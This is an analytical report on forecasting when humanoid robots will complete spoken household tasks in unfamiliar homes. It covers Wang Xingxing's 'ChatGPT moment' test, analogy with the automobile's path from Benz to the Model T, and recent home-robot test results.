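# Forecasting when robots will follow spoken commands in everyday settings, using the history of earlier technologies

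## What is being forecast, and how an analogy gives a date

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical jobs on command, in places its makers never prepared it for. Few robots now in use come close. An industrial arm repeats a motion in a cell that engineers built around it, and a robot vacuum cleaner does one chore. Several companies are building humanoid robots, with two arms and usually two legs, and hope that a learned AI model can control them in both housework and factory work. Forecasters disagree about when that will happen. Some estimate a date by historical analogy. They measure how many years an earlier technology, such as the car or the personal computer, took to go from its first working machine to mass production, then add those years to a starting year for robots.

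The method needs an event definite enough that two people could agree on whether it had happened. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree Robotics in Hangzhou, has offered one. Unitree makes more robot dogs than any other firm and ranks second in humanoid shipments, according to Baptista, Park and Chen in *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says*. Wang speaks of a coming "ChatGPT moment" for embodied intelligence, or AI that controls a physical body, comparing it to the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022.

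### Wang's test

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025, Wang described the event as a single errand. At its owner's command, a humanoid would smoothly hand a bottle of water to one person sitting in a large group, in a place it did not know (Liu and Qiao, 2025, *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years*). This is easy to picture but hard to score, since a robot might manage it once by luck.

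陈, 张 and colleagues (2025), in *【“近”观进博】王兴兴:我们一直在推进让机器人“真的干活*, quote at length a speech that Wang Xingxing gave that November at the Hongqiao forum in Shanghai. He described a robot that enters an everyday setting it has never seen and, with no training on that setting or the objects in it, completes about 80% of the tasks that people give it by voice or text. His examples were small tasks, such as fetching a glass of water or taking something to a particular journalist. He called this a simple idea that might not be exact.

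The sources are slightly inconsistent about where the second 80% came from. The Next Web's *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’* (2026) attributes a double target to the Hongqiao speech, 80% of tasks across 80% of unfamiliar scenes, but the long quotations from that speech contain only one percentage. Both figures appear a month after the speech in 纯钧's *宇树科技CEO王兴兴:具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”或在未来一两年到来* (2025), a report on an interview with Chinese state television in which Wang added that nobody should wait for 100% success. He was still using both figures in April 2026, according to CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026).

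In August 2026 Wang moved the setting indoors, with the robot entering an unfamiliar household and completing roughly 80% of its tasks on spoken or written commands. This quotation omits the second percentage. *机器人产业最快两三年迎来爆发临界点* (吴, 2026) reports him saying that the robot must do this on its own, which rules out teleoperation (remote control by a person). From here on, "Wang's test" means the two-part version, with homes as the settings.

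Its numbers are weaker than they sound. Suppose a home counts as a success when the robot completes at least 80% of the requests people make there, and suppose at least 80% of homes must count. The test sets no minimum for the remaining homes. If every home makes the same number of requests, the share that the robot completes overall is at least

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.64.

A robot could therefore pass while failing 36% of all requests and being useless in one home out of five. A robot that completed 75% of requests in every home would fail the test, even though it would complete more requests overall. The test is also much easier if a task is a single errand rather than a whole chore, and Wang's examples suggest errands. If failures are independent, a robot with an 80% success rate completes five requests in a row only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Wang did not specify a list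 of tasks, a number of homes, a time limit or a penalty for breaking things in any of these statements.

Wang Xingxing's test does require the robot to work in unfamiliar conditions, which is the hard part. He told the August 2026 conference that many models come close to 100% success in a fixed scene after enough data collection and training, but that the rate drops sharply when the object or surroundings change. Success on objects, rooms or tasks that were not in a robot's training is called generalisation, and his test mostly measures this. Other founders have set similar thresholds. Wang He of the Beijing company Galbot wants robots to complete 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without specialised training. According to an article alongside 吴's, he also wants people with no technical skill to be able to bring the robot to a high success rate in their own setting with a little further training,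 a condition Wang Xingxing does not impose.

### The dates he attached to it

Wang has given a date nearly every time he has described the event, and the dates have moved both earlier and later. Even the starting point is uncertain, because *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports two ranges from the August 2025 conference. It gives three to five years for the "ChatGPT moment" and one to three for robots that work on their own in unfamiliar places, but these are the same thing by Wang's definition. Liu and Qiao's article gives a range of one to five years, which covers both.

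At Hongqiao, Wang hoped the turning point would come the following year or the year after, a date that also appears in City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence*. By July 2026, his estimate was two to three years "at the fastest", according to TechNews 科技新報's *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026). In the August speech he kept two to three years as the near end of the range and added a far end of five to ten years. Then OpenAI released its GPT-6 model, and in October Wang told an industry fair in Shanghai that the turning point could come within a year or two, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026). Ten days later he widened the range to one to three years in a speech covered by Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* (2026).

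| When Wang spoke | Time he gave | Calendar years this implies | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | one to five years | 2026–2030 | Liu and Qiao |
| November 2025 | next year or the year after | 2026–2027 | City News Service |
| December 2025 | one to two years | 2026–2027 | 纯钧 |
| April 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 | CGTN |
| August 2026 | two to three years at the fastest, five to ten at the slowest | 2028–2036 | Baptista and colleagues |
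| 12 October 2026 | one to two years | 2027–2028 | China Daily |
| 22 October 2026 | one to three years | 2027–2029 | Global Times |

Press summaries exaggerate these swings by comparing one end of a range with the opposite end of the next. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* (2026) set the October figure against an August belief that the moment "could take a decade to arrive", which was the slowest case. The earliest dates in the ranges moved from 2026 to 2028, then back to 2027. None of the forecast periods in the table has ended, so none of the forecasts has failed yet, though Wang had hoped for a success as early as November 2026. That month, Dir.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи на Unitree вече рисуват и играят шах без предварително обучение* reported that he gave the industry another year or two to fix the main remaining fault, the mismatch between an AI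 model's commands and the robot's movements.

Wang sees more robots fail than most people do, but he also sells them. He made his most cautious statement the day after Unitree's shares began trading, which counts somewhat in its favour. But the October revision rested largely on GPT-6, a new general-purpose AI model, and on hopes for its successor, GPT-7. In the same speech, he said that tests of GPT-6 on his robots had gone very well and that both generalisation and efficiency still had to improve before large-scale use. At Hongqiao he had acknowledged that much of AI progress comes down to luck. A forecast that can move by a year within two months mostly reflects how its author feels about recent news, which is the main reason to want a second method based on something else.

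### Four events that people call arrival

The phrase "ChatGPT moment" is also ambiguous. China Daily explains it as the point at which a technology moves from a concept to widespread adoption. In Wang's Hongqiao speech, one laboratory anywhere in the world reaching 80% would have been enough. Years could separate those two events. A forecaster could mean at least four different events, and a forecast is of little use until its author picks one.

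A robot passes Wang's test. One machine is enough, at any price, with its engineers standing by.

Before a company can sell a robot that passes the test, the robot has to work in a customer's kitchen without the engineers, be safe enough to leave running, and have a price somebody will pay. The Next Web noted in August that Unitree had published no target date for the household robot Wang described.

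Factories mass-produce it, meaning that they make one standard model in large numbers. The forecaster has to choose and state how large. Even counting is difficult. Baptista and colleagues cite a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 humanoids delivered by China in the first half of 2026, while Global Times' *Unitree’s first consumer-grade robotic dog priced at 43,900 yuan, draws 1,000 orders* (2026) gives a research firm's estimate of about 19,100 worldwide for the same six months. The two counts probably cover different machines, but a threshold of 30,000 in half a year would be met on the first count and not on the second.

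The last milestone is likely to be a specified share of homes having a robot that follows spoken commands. Feng reports in *Unitree's Wang Xingxing sees tipping point for embodied robots' mass commercial adoption* that Wang expects commercial customers to adopt robots fastest, followed by industrial customers and then households.

The order is fairly safe for a robot that passes the test, but not for humanoids in general, because factories can turn out large numbers of machines that would fail. The research firm IDC counted more than 18,000 humanoid shipments in 2025, and over 85% of deployments went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to Global Times. In August 2025 Wang predicted that shipments would double every year for the foreseeable future. At that rate, starting from IDC's figure, shipments would pass a million a year in 2031. This could happen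 even if none of those robots could cope with an unfamiliar home, so shipment totals are poor evidence about Wang's test.

### From an earlier technology to a year

Four terms recur in these forecasts. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with the new one. For home robots, it might be household machines that began as expensive prototypes. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened within that class. If five out of twenty such machines reached mass production within ten years, the ten-year base rate is one in four. A lag is the number of years between two named milestones of one technology, such as the 22 years from Carl Benz's motor car of 1886 to Ford's Model T of 1908. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users over time, as when refrigerators went from a few kitchens to nearly all.

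The method itself is short.

1. Choose an analogue, an earlier technology that seems to resemble robots.
2. Choose two milestones in its history.
3. Measure the lag between them.
4. Find the year in which robots reached, or will reach, the earlier milestone.
5. Add the lag to that year.

If the earlier technology reached its first milestone in year a and its second in year b, and robots reach the equivalent of the first in year s, the forecast is that they will reach the equivalent of the second in year s + (b − a). The difficulty lies entirely in the assumptions the forecaster must make to use this formula.

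Choosing an analogue assumes that the same kind of obstacle held both technologies back. If expensive manufacture delayed cars, but robots are delayed by software that can't yet handle an unfamiliar room, then the car's lag is a poor basis for estimating the robot's. Wang said in 2025 that the hardware was already more than adequate and that the AI was far behind, which suggests that software is the obstacle for robots. Anyone who knows roughly what date each analogue will produce can also pick the one that gives the date they already believed. A single analogue is a reference class of one, so it gives a year with no indication of how wrong it might be.

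The choice of milestones assumes that each has a counterpart in robotics. The usual starting point is the first working machine, meaning the earliest one that does the job for a user outside a demonstration. It is reasonably clear which cars meet that definition, but harder to decide whether a robot that dances on television or carries boxes in a pilot project does. The end point is also hard to match, because 40,000 humanoids of many designs are not equivalent to 40,000 copies of one standard model.

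Measuring the lag means assuming that it reflects the technology, and not a war, a patent dispute or one manufacturer's stubbornness. It also leaves out failed technologies, because only those that reached mass production have a lag to measure. Forecasts based on measured lags will therefore be too optimistic about a machine that may never be mass-produced.

Choosing a starting year also assumes that robots have reached the first milestone, or will reach it at a date somebody can name. Each year of error in the starting year moves the forecast by one year. Finally, adding the lag unchanged assumes that progress is as fast now as it was then, although factories, finance and engineering tools have all changed since.

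Wang's own 2025 forecast depends on his judgement of how far along robotics was. 网易 (2025) reported him likening the state of robotics to "one to three years before ChatGPT's release". The analogue is the chatbot, the end point is its release, the lag is one to three years and the starting year is 2025, which gives 2026 to 2028. zhangxinyue reported the same one to three years from the conference. Wang did not measure that lag between two dated events, so his judgement determined the date. Had he thought that robots stood where chatbots stood six years before ChatGPT, the same analogue would have given 2031. At Hongqiao he described the resemblance as a field that had found its direction but not reached the critical point, which could be true of a technology for one year or for ten.

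An analogy with dated milestones at both ends is harder to adjust in this way, but forecasters can still choose very different starting years. Suppose an earlier technology took 20 years to go from first working machine to mass production. A forecaster who thinks a 2026 robot counts as the first working machine gets 2046. Another forecaster, who counts only a robot that passes Wang's test and accepts the slowest estimate in his August speech, 2036, gets 2056 from the same history. In that second forecast, the lag starts when a robot passes Wang's test, and 2056 is the date for mass production.

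## The automobile: from Benz's car to the Model T

The car began as an expensive, unreliable machine and became an ordinary family possession within about forty years. Robot makers hope for something similar, and the car's history has firm dates. Ford's Model T came 22 years after Carl Benz's motor car, but the lag to a car in production can be as short as 8 years or longer than a century, depending on which two events a forecaster picks.

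### From a steam wagon to the family car

In 1769 the French inventor Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a large three-wheeled steam wagon to carry artillery. It moved at walking pace. Nearly forty years later the Swiss inventor François Isaac de Rivaz built a vehicle with an internal combustion engine, more than seventy years before Benz's car.

Benz started with stationary engines. His first gasoline engine ran on New Year's Eve 1879, according to Mercedes-Benz Group's *The original "Benz Patent Motor Car", 1886*, and it sold well enough to give him time to work on a vehicle. He finished a three-wheeled two-seater in 1885, with a new engine of three-quarters of a horsepower, and applied for a patent on 29 January 1886. Newspapers reported the car's first public outing that July. In August 1888 his wife, Bertha, took an improved version without his knowledge and drove with their two sons from Mannheim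 to Pforzheim and back, a journey of 180 kilometres. Her car arguably has a better claim to be the first working machine than the one in his patent application, because she used it for a real journey. The difference is only two years, so 1886 is a reasonable starting point.

In 1894 Benz introduced the Velo, a light and fairly cheap car. His company built 67 that year, 134 the next, and about 1,200 in all before production stopped in 1902. The American manufacturer Ransom E. Olds began making his Curved Dash Oldsmobile in 1901, on an early form of assembly line. The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900–1995* (1997) lists only 14,800 automobiles registered in the United States in 1901, though many of the figures in the series are estimates.

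Ford built its first Model T on 12 August 1908 and put the car on sale on 1 October, according to IEEE Spectrum. Five years later, Ford introduced the moving assembly line, which carries each car past workers who each add a part. Kim and Mauborgne (2004), two professors at the business school Insead, write that most American households had a car by 1923.

| Milestone | Year | Years after Benz's patent application (1886) | Years after Cugnot's wagon (1769) |
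|---|---|---|---|
| Benz Velo | 1894 | 8 | 125 |
| Curved Dash Oldsmobile | 1901 | 15 | 132 |
| Model T goes on sale | 1908 | 22 | 139 |
| Moving assembly line | 1913 | 27 | 144 |
| Car in half of US households | about 1923 | 37 | 154 |

The 1923 date is plausible but not certain. Americans registered 13.3 million automobiles that year, enough for half of all households only if the country had no more than about 26.5 million households and each car belonged to a different household. Some cars belonged to businesses, and some families presumably had two. If business cars and second cars made up a quarter of registrations, the number of households with a car would not have reached 13 million until about 1925, when registrations stood at 17.5 million, and the lag would be 39 years.

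Choosing Cugnot's wagon as the first working machine changes the forecast much more. The lag to the Model T becomes 139 years, and adding that to 2026 gives 2165, compared with 2048 using Benz's car. There are good reasons to leave Cugnot out. A wagon that hauls guns at walking pace does little that a team of horses cannot, and the light gasoline engine that Benz used was more than a century away. But these reasons are easy to see only because Benz's car came later. Suppose somebody in 1770 had taken Cugnot's wagon for the first working machine and had somehow known that the lag would be 22 years. They would have expected the equivalent of the Model T in 1791, 117 years too early.

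### Where mass production begins

The end point is debatable. Mercedes-Benz Group calls the Velo the world's first production car. The Curved Dash is known as the first mass-produced car, but Kim and Mauborgne give that title to the Model T. All three claims can be true if each uses a different threshold.

Even the Model T's launch is an odd place to stop counting the years, because Ford was not yet mass-producing the car. At the Piquette Avenue plant in Detroit, workers assembled cars at separate stations, on workbenches and sawhorses, according to Ford (2023). They finished 11 Model Ts in the first full month. Buyers ordered 15,000 cars within two days of the launch, more than Ford made in the whole first year. The figures below, which Ford's production department compiled in 1927, cover the United States. The runabout was the basic two-seat version.

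| Year | Model Ts made | Price of the runabout |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 10,666 | $825 |
| 1910 | 19,050 | $900 |
| 1911 | 34,858 | $680 |
| 1912 | 68,733 | $590 |
| 1913 | 170,211 | $525 |
| 1914 (ten months) | 202,667 | $440 |
| 1915 | 308,162 | $390 |
| 1916 | 501,462 | $345 |
| 1922 | 1,301,067 | $319 |
| 1925 | 1,911,705 | $260 |

The figures up to 1916 are for Ford's financial years, and the 1913 financial year ended on 30 September. Ford dates its moving assembly line to 7 October 1913. The assembly line usually gets the credit for the growth in output and the fall in price, but yearly output had already grown sixteenfold and the price had fallen by 36% before it was introduced.

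A little of that growth may have come from earlier trials. In April 1913 Ford tried a moving line for the flywheel magneto, which supplied current for the ignition. One worker had needed about 20 minutes to assemble a magneto. Ford split the job into 29 steps and cut the time to 13 minutes, and eventually to five, according to the company history *The Moving Assembly Line Debuted at the Highland Park Plant*. Lines for engines and transmissions followed. On the first line for whole cars, a rope and windlass dragged the chassis slowly along 150 feet of factory floor while 140 assemblers attached parts. Even this crude line cut assembly time per car from twelve and a half hours to less than six, and by early 1914 the time was down to 93 minutes. *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops*, an article by The Henry Ford, the museum that Henry Ford founded, dates the first use on complete chassis to August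 1913, two months before the date the company marks as the line's anniversary.

The 93 minutes must be the time taken to assemble a single car, although the museum's article gives it as the interval between finished cars. The Henry Ford's *K-12 Research Guide* reports that by April 1914 three parallel lines could assemble more than 1,200 chassis in eight hours, or about one every 24 seconds.

The lag between Benz's patent application and mass production depends on the threshold for mass production. Ford passed 10,000 cars of one model in a year in 1909, 23 years after the application, 100,000 in 1913, after 27 years, and a million in 1922, after 36 years. The familiar 22-year lag ends in 1908 with the first sale of the Model T, which was then handmade, and nobody could have been sure at the time that it was the right design. The equivalent for robots would be the launch of one successful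 model, which might look unremarkable at the time and would not be identifiable from total shipments of all designs.

### A comparison from 2018

Berengueres (2018), in *Using smartphones for low-cost robotics*, compared the history of robots with that of the automobile. In a short passage headed "Robot revolution, slower than the automobile", he counted 39 years from Benz's patent on the gasoline engine, which he dated to 1879, to the Model T in 1908. He set that against the 62 years between 1956, when the first industrial robot company, Unimation, was founded, and 2018. The passage introduced his main argument, that humanoid robots should use ordinary phones as their computers because phones are cheaper, improve faster and already have millions of apps.

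The subtraction is wrong, since 1908 minus 1879 is 29. The correct figure strengthens his point, because it means robotics had taken more than twice as long as the car, rather than about one and a half times as long, and still had no mass-market humanoid.

The comparison has bigger problems than the arithmetic. The two lags start from different kinds of event. Benz's 1879 engine was a stationary machine that first ran on the last night of that year, and the car he finished in 1885 had a different engine. Unimation was a company that made industrial robots, which were never meant for homes. The car's lag is also complete, while the robot's was still running when Berengueres wrote and had reached 70 years by 2026. Berengueres did not predict a date from these figures. He wrote only that they might lead some historians to ask when a mass market for robots would arrive.

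### Did a price threshold set off adoption?

Berengueres also offered an explanation based on price. Before the Model T, he wrote, a typical car cost two years of an average American family's income, and mass adoption took off when Ford brought the price down to six months' income. If this were right, forecasters could predict the adoption of robots by tracking their price instead of counting years.

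The figure of two years' income holds up reasonably well. Berengueres cites an article by Kim and Mauborgne that prices the handmade luxury cars of the period at around $1,500 but does not mention incomes. *The Ford Model T*, on their Blue Ocean Strategy website, says $1,500 was twice the average annual family income, which implies an income of $750. *100 Years of U.S. Consumer Spending* (Dolfman and McSweeney, 2006) reports the same average for American households in 1901, based on government surveys. Car prices varied widely, though, and Ford's Model K cost about $2,800 in 1906.

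The six-month figure does not hold for 1908. The first Model T cost $850, and

850 ÷ 750 ≈ 1.13 years, or nearly 14 months.

A price of $850 equaled six months' income only for a family earning $1,700 a year, more than double the 1901 average. Six months of the average 1901 income was $375, and the runabout did not cost less than that until 1916. Because incomes rose in the meantime, its price probably fell below six months' income some years before 1916, but well after the launch. Kim and Mauborgne give a price of $609 for 1909, which makes the price appear to fall faster than it did. According to Ford's own figures, the runabout cost $825 that year and $900 the next.

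In 1906, two years before the Model T, Ford introduced the smaller Model N at $500, about what the average person earned in a year, according to IEEE Spectrum. Households often had several earners, so that was about eight months' income for the average family. The Model N was therefore much closer to the supposed threshold than the Model T was.

Registrations provide a more direct test. If the Model T set off adoption, the number of cars should have grown faster after 1908 than before. The average yearly growth factors for the eight years on each side are

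1900 to 1908: (194,400 ÷ 8,000)^(1/8) ≈ 1.49

1908 to 1916: (3,367,889 ÷ 194,400)^(1/8) ≈ 1.43

Registrations grew 49% a year before the Model T and 43% a year after it, so the doubling time rose from about 21 months to about 23. Registrations rose unusually quickly in 1909 and 1910, by 57% and 50%, but the Model T can't explain much of that. Ford made fewer than 30,000 Model Ts in those two financial years, while registrations rose by 264,000.

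The adoption of cars was already well under way when Ford cut its price, but the cut probably kept it going. With growth of more than 40% a year, carmakers soon run out of rich customers, and by 1916 the country was adding about a million cars a year, while Ford was making half a million. Growing sales also allowed further price cuts, because Ford could spread its fixed costs over more cars.

Robot sales give another reason to doubt a simple price threshold. Berengueres put the price of Pepper, a humanoid made by the Japanese company SoftBank, at about $20,000, and that of its smaller relative Nao at about $10,000. Dolfman and McSweeney give $50,302 as the average American household income in 2003, so Pepper cost less than five months' income and Nao less than two and a half. Both were below the six months' income that supposedly set off mass adoption of the car, yet Berengueres estimated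 their combined sales at only about 11,000. The likely reason, as he noted, is that Pepper did little for its owner that a phone could not do. Affordability may be necessary, but it doesn't help much if the machine isn't useful. Berengueres hoped that apps would make the robots useful, while in 2026 robot makers mostly hope that a learned AI model will.

### What took 22 years, and what robots would have to repeat

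Much of the work between 1886 and 1908 went into improving the car itself. Benz's first car had 0.75 horsepower. In 1897 his company tried a two-cylinder engine, found it unsatisfactory and replaced it at once. By 1900 the company had engines of up to 16 horsepower, and the Model T had 20. Benz also solved the problem of steering in 1893. Kim and Mauborgne note that the luxury cars that came before the Model T still often broke down. Robots need the same kind of work. A robot that can carry out an AI model's commands in a test may still wear out after a year in a kitchen, although Wang Xingxing considers the hardware more than adequate already.

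Robots ought to reach mass production faster than cars did, because robot companies don't need to invent the methods. Before Ford, skilled craftsmen gathered around one workstation and built a car piece by piece, which typically took 21 days. Ford used interchangeable parts, so that any part fitted any car, and divided the work into small tasks that unskilled workers could do. According to Kim and Mauborgne, it then made a car in four days, which includes more than the 93 minutes of final assembly. Berengueres wrote in 2018 that workers assembled every humanoid then on sale by hand or in small batches, but low demand would explain that just as well as a lack of know-how. To the extent that the car's lag was time spent learning to build cars in quantity, it is too long an estimate for robots.

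The comparison of price with income also applies to home robots, but they compete with different alternatives than the car did. Kim and Mauborgne argue that Ford based his target price on the $400 horse-drawn carriage and ignored the prices of other cars. The Model T runabout first cost less than a carriage in 1915, seven years after the launch. A home robot has to compete with a cleaner's wages, single-purpose appliances, and people doing the chores themselves for free.

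The early car's need for fuel has hardly any counterpart in robots. Benz's first car ran on ligroin, a light petroleum solvent. The Model T could run on gasoline, kerosene or ethanol, which helped drivers far from a supplier. A robot charges from a wall socket, which most homes in rich countries have had for generations. Its battery may limit how long it works, but it doesn't need a new supply network.

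Household robots will face a repair problem similar to that of early cars. Those cars needed expert mechanics, who were expensive and scarce, while a horse and carriage was much easier to maintain. Ford designed the Model T so that ordinary owners could fix it. A household robot with dozens of joints will need either someone nearby who can repair it or a design that lets its owner replace a broken hand. A company's own engineers can look after its first thousand robots, but the company will probably have to solve the repair problem before it can ship a million.

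Opponents of the car tore up roads and ringed parked cars with barbed wire. In 1906 Woodrow Wilson complained that nothing had done more than the car to spread socialist feeling, because it displayed the arrogance of the rich. Car registrations still grew by 37% that year. Household robots may also provoke hostility, over jobs or cameras in the home, but the car's history gives little reason to add years to the forecast because of it.

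In 1908 pavement was rare outside a few big-city streets, and rain turned the dirt roads to mud that stopped most cars but not horses. Ford built the Model T for these conditions, with strong vanadium steel and a suspension that let the wheels move far up and down, so it could cross ruts, shallow streams and rocky farm lanes. For a robot, the closest equivalent to a bad road is an unfamiliar home, with its clutter, stairs and oddly placed cupboards. Robot makers can't rebuild people's houses, so they have to build robots that can cope with them as they are.

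The Model T had a driver to see the ruts and decide where to go, so the car itself only had to be strong enough for bad roads. Kim and Mauborgne note that people could learn to drive one in a day. None of the 22 years between Benz's car and the Model T went into making a car that could drive itself, so the lag includes no time for achieving generalisation, which Wang's test mostly measures. A remote operator could do the driver's job for a home robot, and a company might mass-produce such robots on something like Ford's schedule. These robots would not pass the test, because Wang requires the robot to do the work on its own.

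## Which robot counts as the first working one

To apply the car's lag to robots, a forecaster needs a starting year, and the plausible choices range from 1961 to some future year. Benz's 1886 car did the same job as the Model T, carrying people along ordinary roads, but did it poorly. The equivalent robot would do a general-purpose robot's job poorly. It would carry out a variety of requests in someone's home, for that person's benefit and without engineers present, which most of the famous early robots did not do.

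### A factory arm, a laboratory robot and a humanoid

In 1961 General Motors put Unimate, the first industrial robot, to work at a plant in New Jersey. It lifted hot castings out of a die-casting machine, which was unpleasant and dangerous work for people. Someone moved the arm through the steps of the job, and it then repeated the stored positions. It had no camera, so it would have missed a casting that landed half a metre from its usual place, and it could not respond to requests.

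Unimate was a working machine, because a customer relied on it in ordinary production. But it doesn't count as the first working robot for this forecast, because it repeated a programmed routine and did not follow spoken commands. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, note that the large majority of industrial robots still follow scripted or teleoperated routines.

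Shakey, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972, came closer in that it accepted typed commands in simple English and worked out the steps itself. When its makers told it to push a block off a platform that it could not reach, it found a ramp, pushed it against the platform, rolled up and pushed the block off. However, nobody outside the laboratory had any use for Shakey, since it had no arms and worked only in a few rooms that the researchers had furnished with large, plain blocks it could recognize through its camera.

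Honda's ASIMO, introduced in 2000, looked much more like the robots people expected to own. It walked on two legs and could climb stairs, and a later version recognised faces, gestures and a set of spoken commands. Honda used it mainly for demonstrations, never sold it for housework and retired it in 2022. The robots that did best in the home tests described below have wheels, so walking may not be necessary, yet a forecaster who starts from ASIMO treats it as the hard part of the problem.

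The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that iRobot launched in 2002, arguably has a better claim than ASIMO to be the first working robot. It cleaned floors in homes its makers had never seen, for people who had paid for it. Rivière and Denain put the combined market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion. But the Roomba is the first working machine for only one chore, and it can't do another when its owner asks.

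### Robots that turn a request into actions

In 2022 researchers at Google connected a robot to a large language model, a neural network trained on text. Such a model can suggest that a spilled drink calls for a sponge, but it has no idea whether the robot can reach one. Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, solved this by giving each of the robot's short skills, such as picking up a sponge, two scores:

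score of a skill = (how well it serves the request) × (chance that the robot can do it from here)

The language model supplied the first number, and a second model, trained on robot experience, supplied the other. The robot performed the skill with the highest score, then scored all the skills again for the next step. Given 101 requests in a mock office kitchen, this system, SayCan, chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% and completed 74%. In the real office kitchen, it completed 60%. Both kitchens and the objects were familiar to the robot.

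RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, replaced the separate parts with a single vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It was also trained on images and text from the web, so it could recognise things that were missing from its robot data. In *RT-2*, Zitkovich and colleagues (2023) reported about 62% success with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32% for the previous model. The web data did not teach it new movements, so it could only move in ways that its robot data had shown it.

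SayCan makes 2022 a reasonable start date for the current approach. But it was still a demonstration in its makers' building, so it more closely resembles the stationary engine Benz first ran in 1879 than his car.

### Tests in homes the robot had never seen

The most useful evidence about unfamiliar homes comes from Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for other firms' robots and for its own experiments. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms and simple pincers for hands. Its training data included about 400 hours of such robots doing housework in about 100 homes, and far more data from other robots and the web.

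The researchers then took the robots to three real homes that were not in the training data. They gave a short command to put dishes in the sink, an item in a drawer or clothes in a laundry basket, and the model chose the steps. They ran ten trials of each task, many of which took two to five minutes. Black and colleagues report consistent success in every home.

The researchers scored these trials by points, however, so the results are not success rates in Wang's sense. The dish task began with four dishes and offered eight points, one for picking up each dish and one for putting it in the sink. Without finishing the task, a robot could score 50% by picking up all four dishes and dropping them on the floor, or 75% by putting three in the sink and ignoring the fourth. The average score can't be lower than the share of requests completed in full, and it will usually be higher. The researchers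 also removed some trials that ended early because of robot faults, time limits or other causes. The training data included all of these tasks, so only the homes, furniture and particular objects were new.

A second experiment is closer to Wang's errands. In two unfamiliar kitchens, the robot was told to put one of five objects in a drawer or sink. The researchers placed the named object farthest away, so a robot that ignored the command would choose it no more than about 20% of the time. Physical Intelligence reports these results:

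| Objects | Chose the right one | Put it in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds that were in the training data | 86% | 83% |
| Kinds that were not, such as a funnel and safety goggles | 94% | 94% |

The success rate was probably higher for unfamiliar objects because that part of the experiment used only the drawer, while the familiar objects also included plates and cutting boards that had to go in the sink. Still, both rates are above 80%, which makes this the best evidence that a robot could already pass a lenient version of Wang's test, with single errands as the tasks. To pass, the robot would have to succeed in many more than two homes.

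New rooms may also be less of an obstacle than they seem, at least for tasks the model knows. In mock homes, the model trained in 104 other places did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. The failures that Black and colleagues list are ordinary. Some drawers had unfamiliar handles, some cabinets were hard to open, the robot's arm could hide the spill it was wiping, and the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

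A year later Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, tested a newer model from the same company in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. They gave the robot 14 scenarios, such as tidying up or cleaning a spill, each as a sequence of three to six instructions. The new model followed a much larger share of the instructions than its predecessors did. But people had already divided each goal into steps, which is part of the work an owner would want the robot to do.

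Across all their experiments, Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks from the training data. On new tasks, or tasks new to a particular robot, the rates were between 60% and 80%. They say they can't be certain which tasks were new, because such a large dataset may include related skills under other names.

The robot needed more help with long tasks that were new to it. According to Ai and colleagues, asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not have worked. Instead, a person told it each step, such as picking up the potato or opening the air fryer. The researchers then used the recorded instructions to train a planning model, which could direct the robot about as well as the person had. An owner could presumably give such instructions, which is much easier than programming. But this coaching counts as training on the task, which Wang's test does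 not allow.

Ai and colleagues had the model fold shirts using a pair of heavy industrial arms for which they had no folding data, and it succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Practice would probably have improved the operators' results, but some of the failures must come from the arms, the grippers or the controls, and a better AI model may not prevent those failures.

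The company ran all of these tests itself, and The Decoder attributed the results to the company when it covered π0.7. The test design is unusually informative for this field, but outsiders have not repeated the tests in homes they chose.

### Errands and whole chores

Success rates fall sharply when the task is a whole chore rather than a single action. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports results for a recent model on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, with 50 attempts at each. The model averaged 78.1% on single actions, such as opening a drawer or turning on a tap. It loaded the dishwasher in 54% of attempts, fetched toasted bread in 28%, prepared coffee in 22% and packed two identical lunches in 6%. The number of steps does not fully explain these differences, since the model scrubbed a cutting board successfully in 90% of attempts. With 50 attempts, a result near 50% has a margin of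 error of about 14 percentage points, which is small compared with the range from 6% to 90%.

BEHAVIOR-1K, another simulated benchmark, is harder still. A run succeeds only if the robot meets every condition of the task. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) examines the model that won the benchmark's 2025 challenge of 50 household tasks. The paper relies mainly on partial credit because full successes were so rare. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026) reports a similar conclusion from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field.

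The 88% failure rate is much worse than the 60% to 80% success rates that Ai and colleagues reported, probably largely because the results rest on different definitions of a task. Simulation may also understate how well some models work, because simulated objects don't behave quite like real ones. Real robots can do badly too, even on short tasks. One model in *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost benchmark that uses a real robot, completed only 12 of 25 attempts at five tasks of kinds it had trained on. It opened an oven once in five tries.

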